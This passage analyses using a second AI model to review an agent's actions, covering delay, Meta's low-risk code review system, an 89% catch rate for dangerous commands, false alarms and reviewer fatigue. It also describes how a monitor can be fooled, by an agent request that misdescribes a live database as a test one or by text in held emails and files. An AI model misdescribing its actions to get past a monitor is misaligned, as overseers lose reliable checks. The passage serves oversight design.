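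If a second model reviews every action, the delay can end as soon as the check does, which can be within seconds at any hour. If each check takes ten seconds, 20 steps add only about three minutes of waiting. Meta has an automated system that reviews code changes it considers low-risk, and the system has handled more than 535,000 of them. A study of the system reports that their median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. It also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330% lower", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Low-risk changes would probably have been quicker anyway, and these times don't show whether the system catches mistakes.

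Models may catch dangerous commands better than people do, as the automated check did in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, where it caught 89%. If one in 1,000 of the company's 5,000 daily actions were a mistake, there would be about five mistakes a day, and a check that good would miss one roughly every two days. It could miss more, because ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong invoice total, may be harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

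False alarms are also a problem. If the model flags 5% of the correct actions, an assumed figure, the reviewer receives about 250 of them a day along with four or five mistakes. There is time to read them all, but only about one in 57 is a real mistake, and after a few days the reviewer may start approving everything. Cancelling every flagged action automatically would avoid this, but the agents would have to revise or request again about 250 correct actions a day.

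A second model can also repeat the first one's mistakes. If the agent's request wrongly describes a live database as a test database, a reviewing model that sees only the request will probably accept the description. The reviewing model should therefore get its information separately, for example by checking whether the database has received any bookings in the past hour. It should also be able to approve or block only the action under review, because text in a held email or file could mislead it too.
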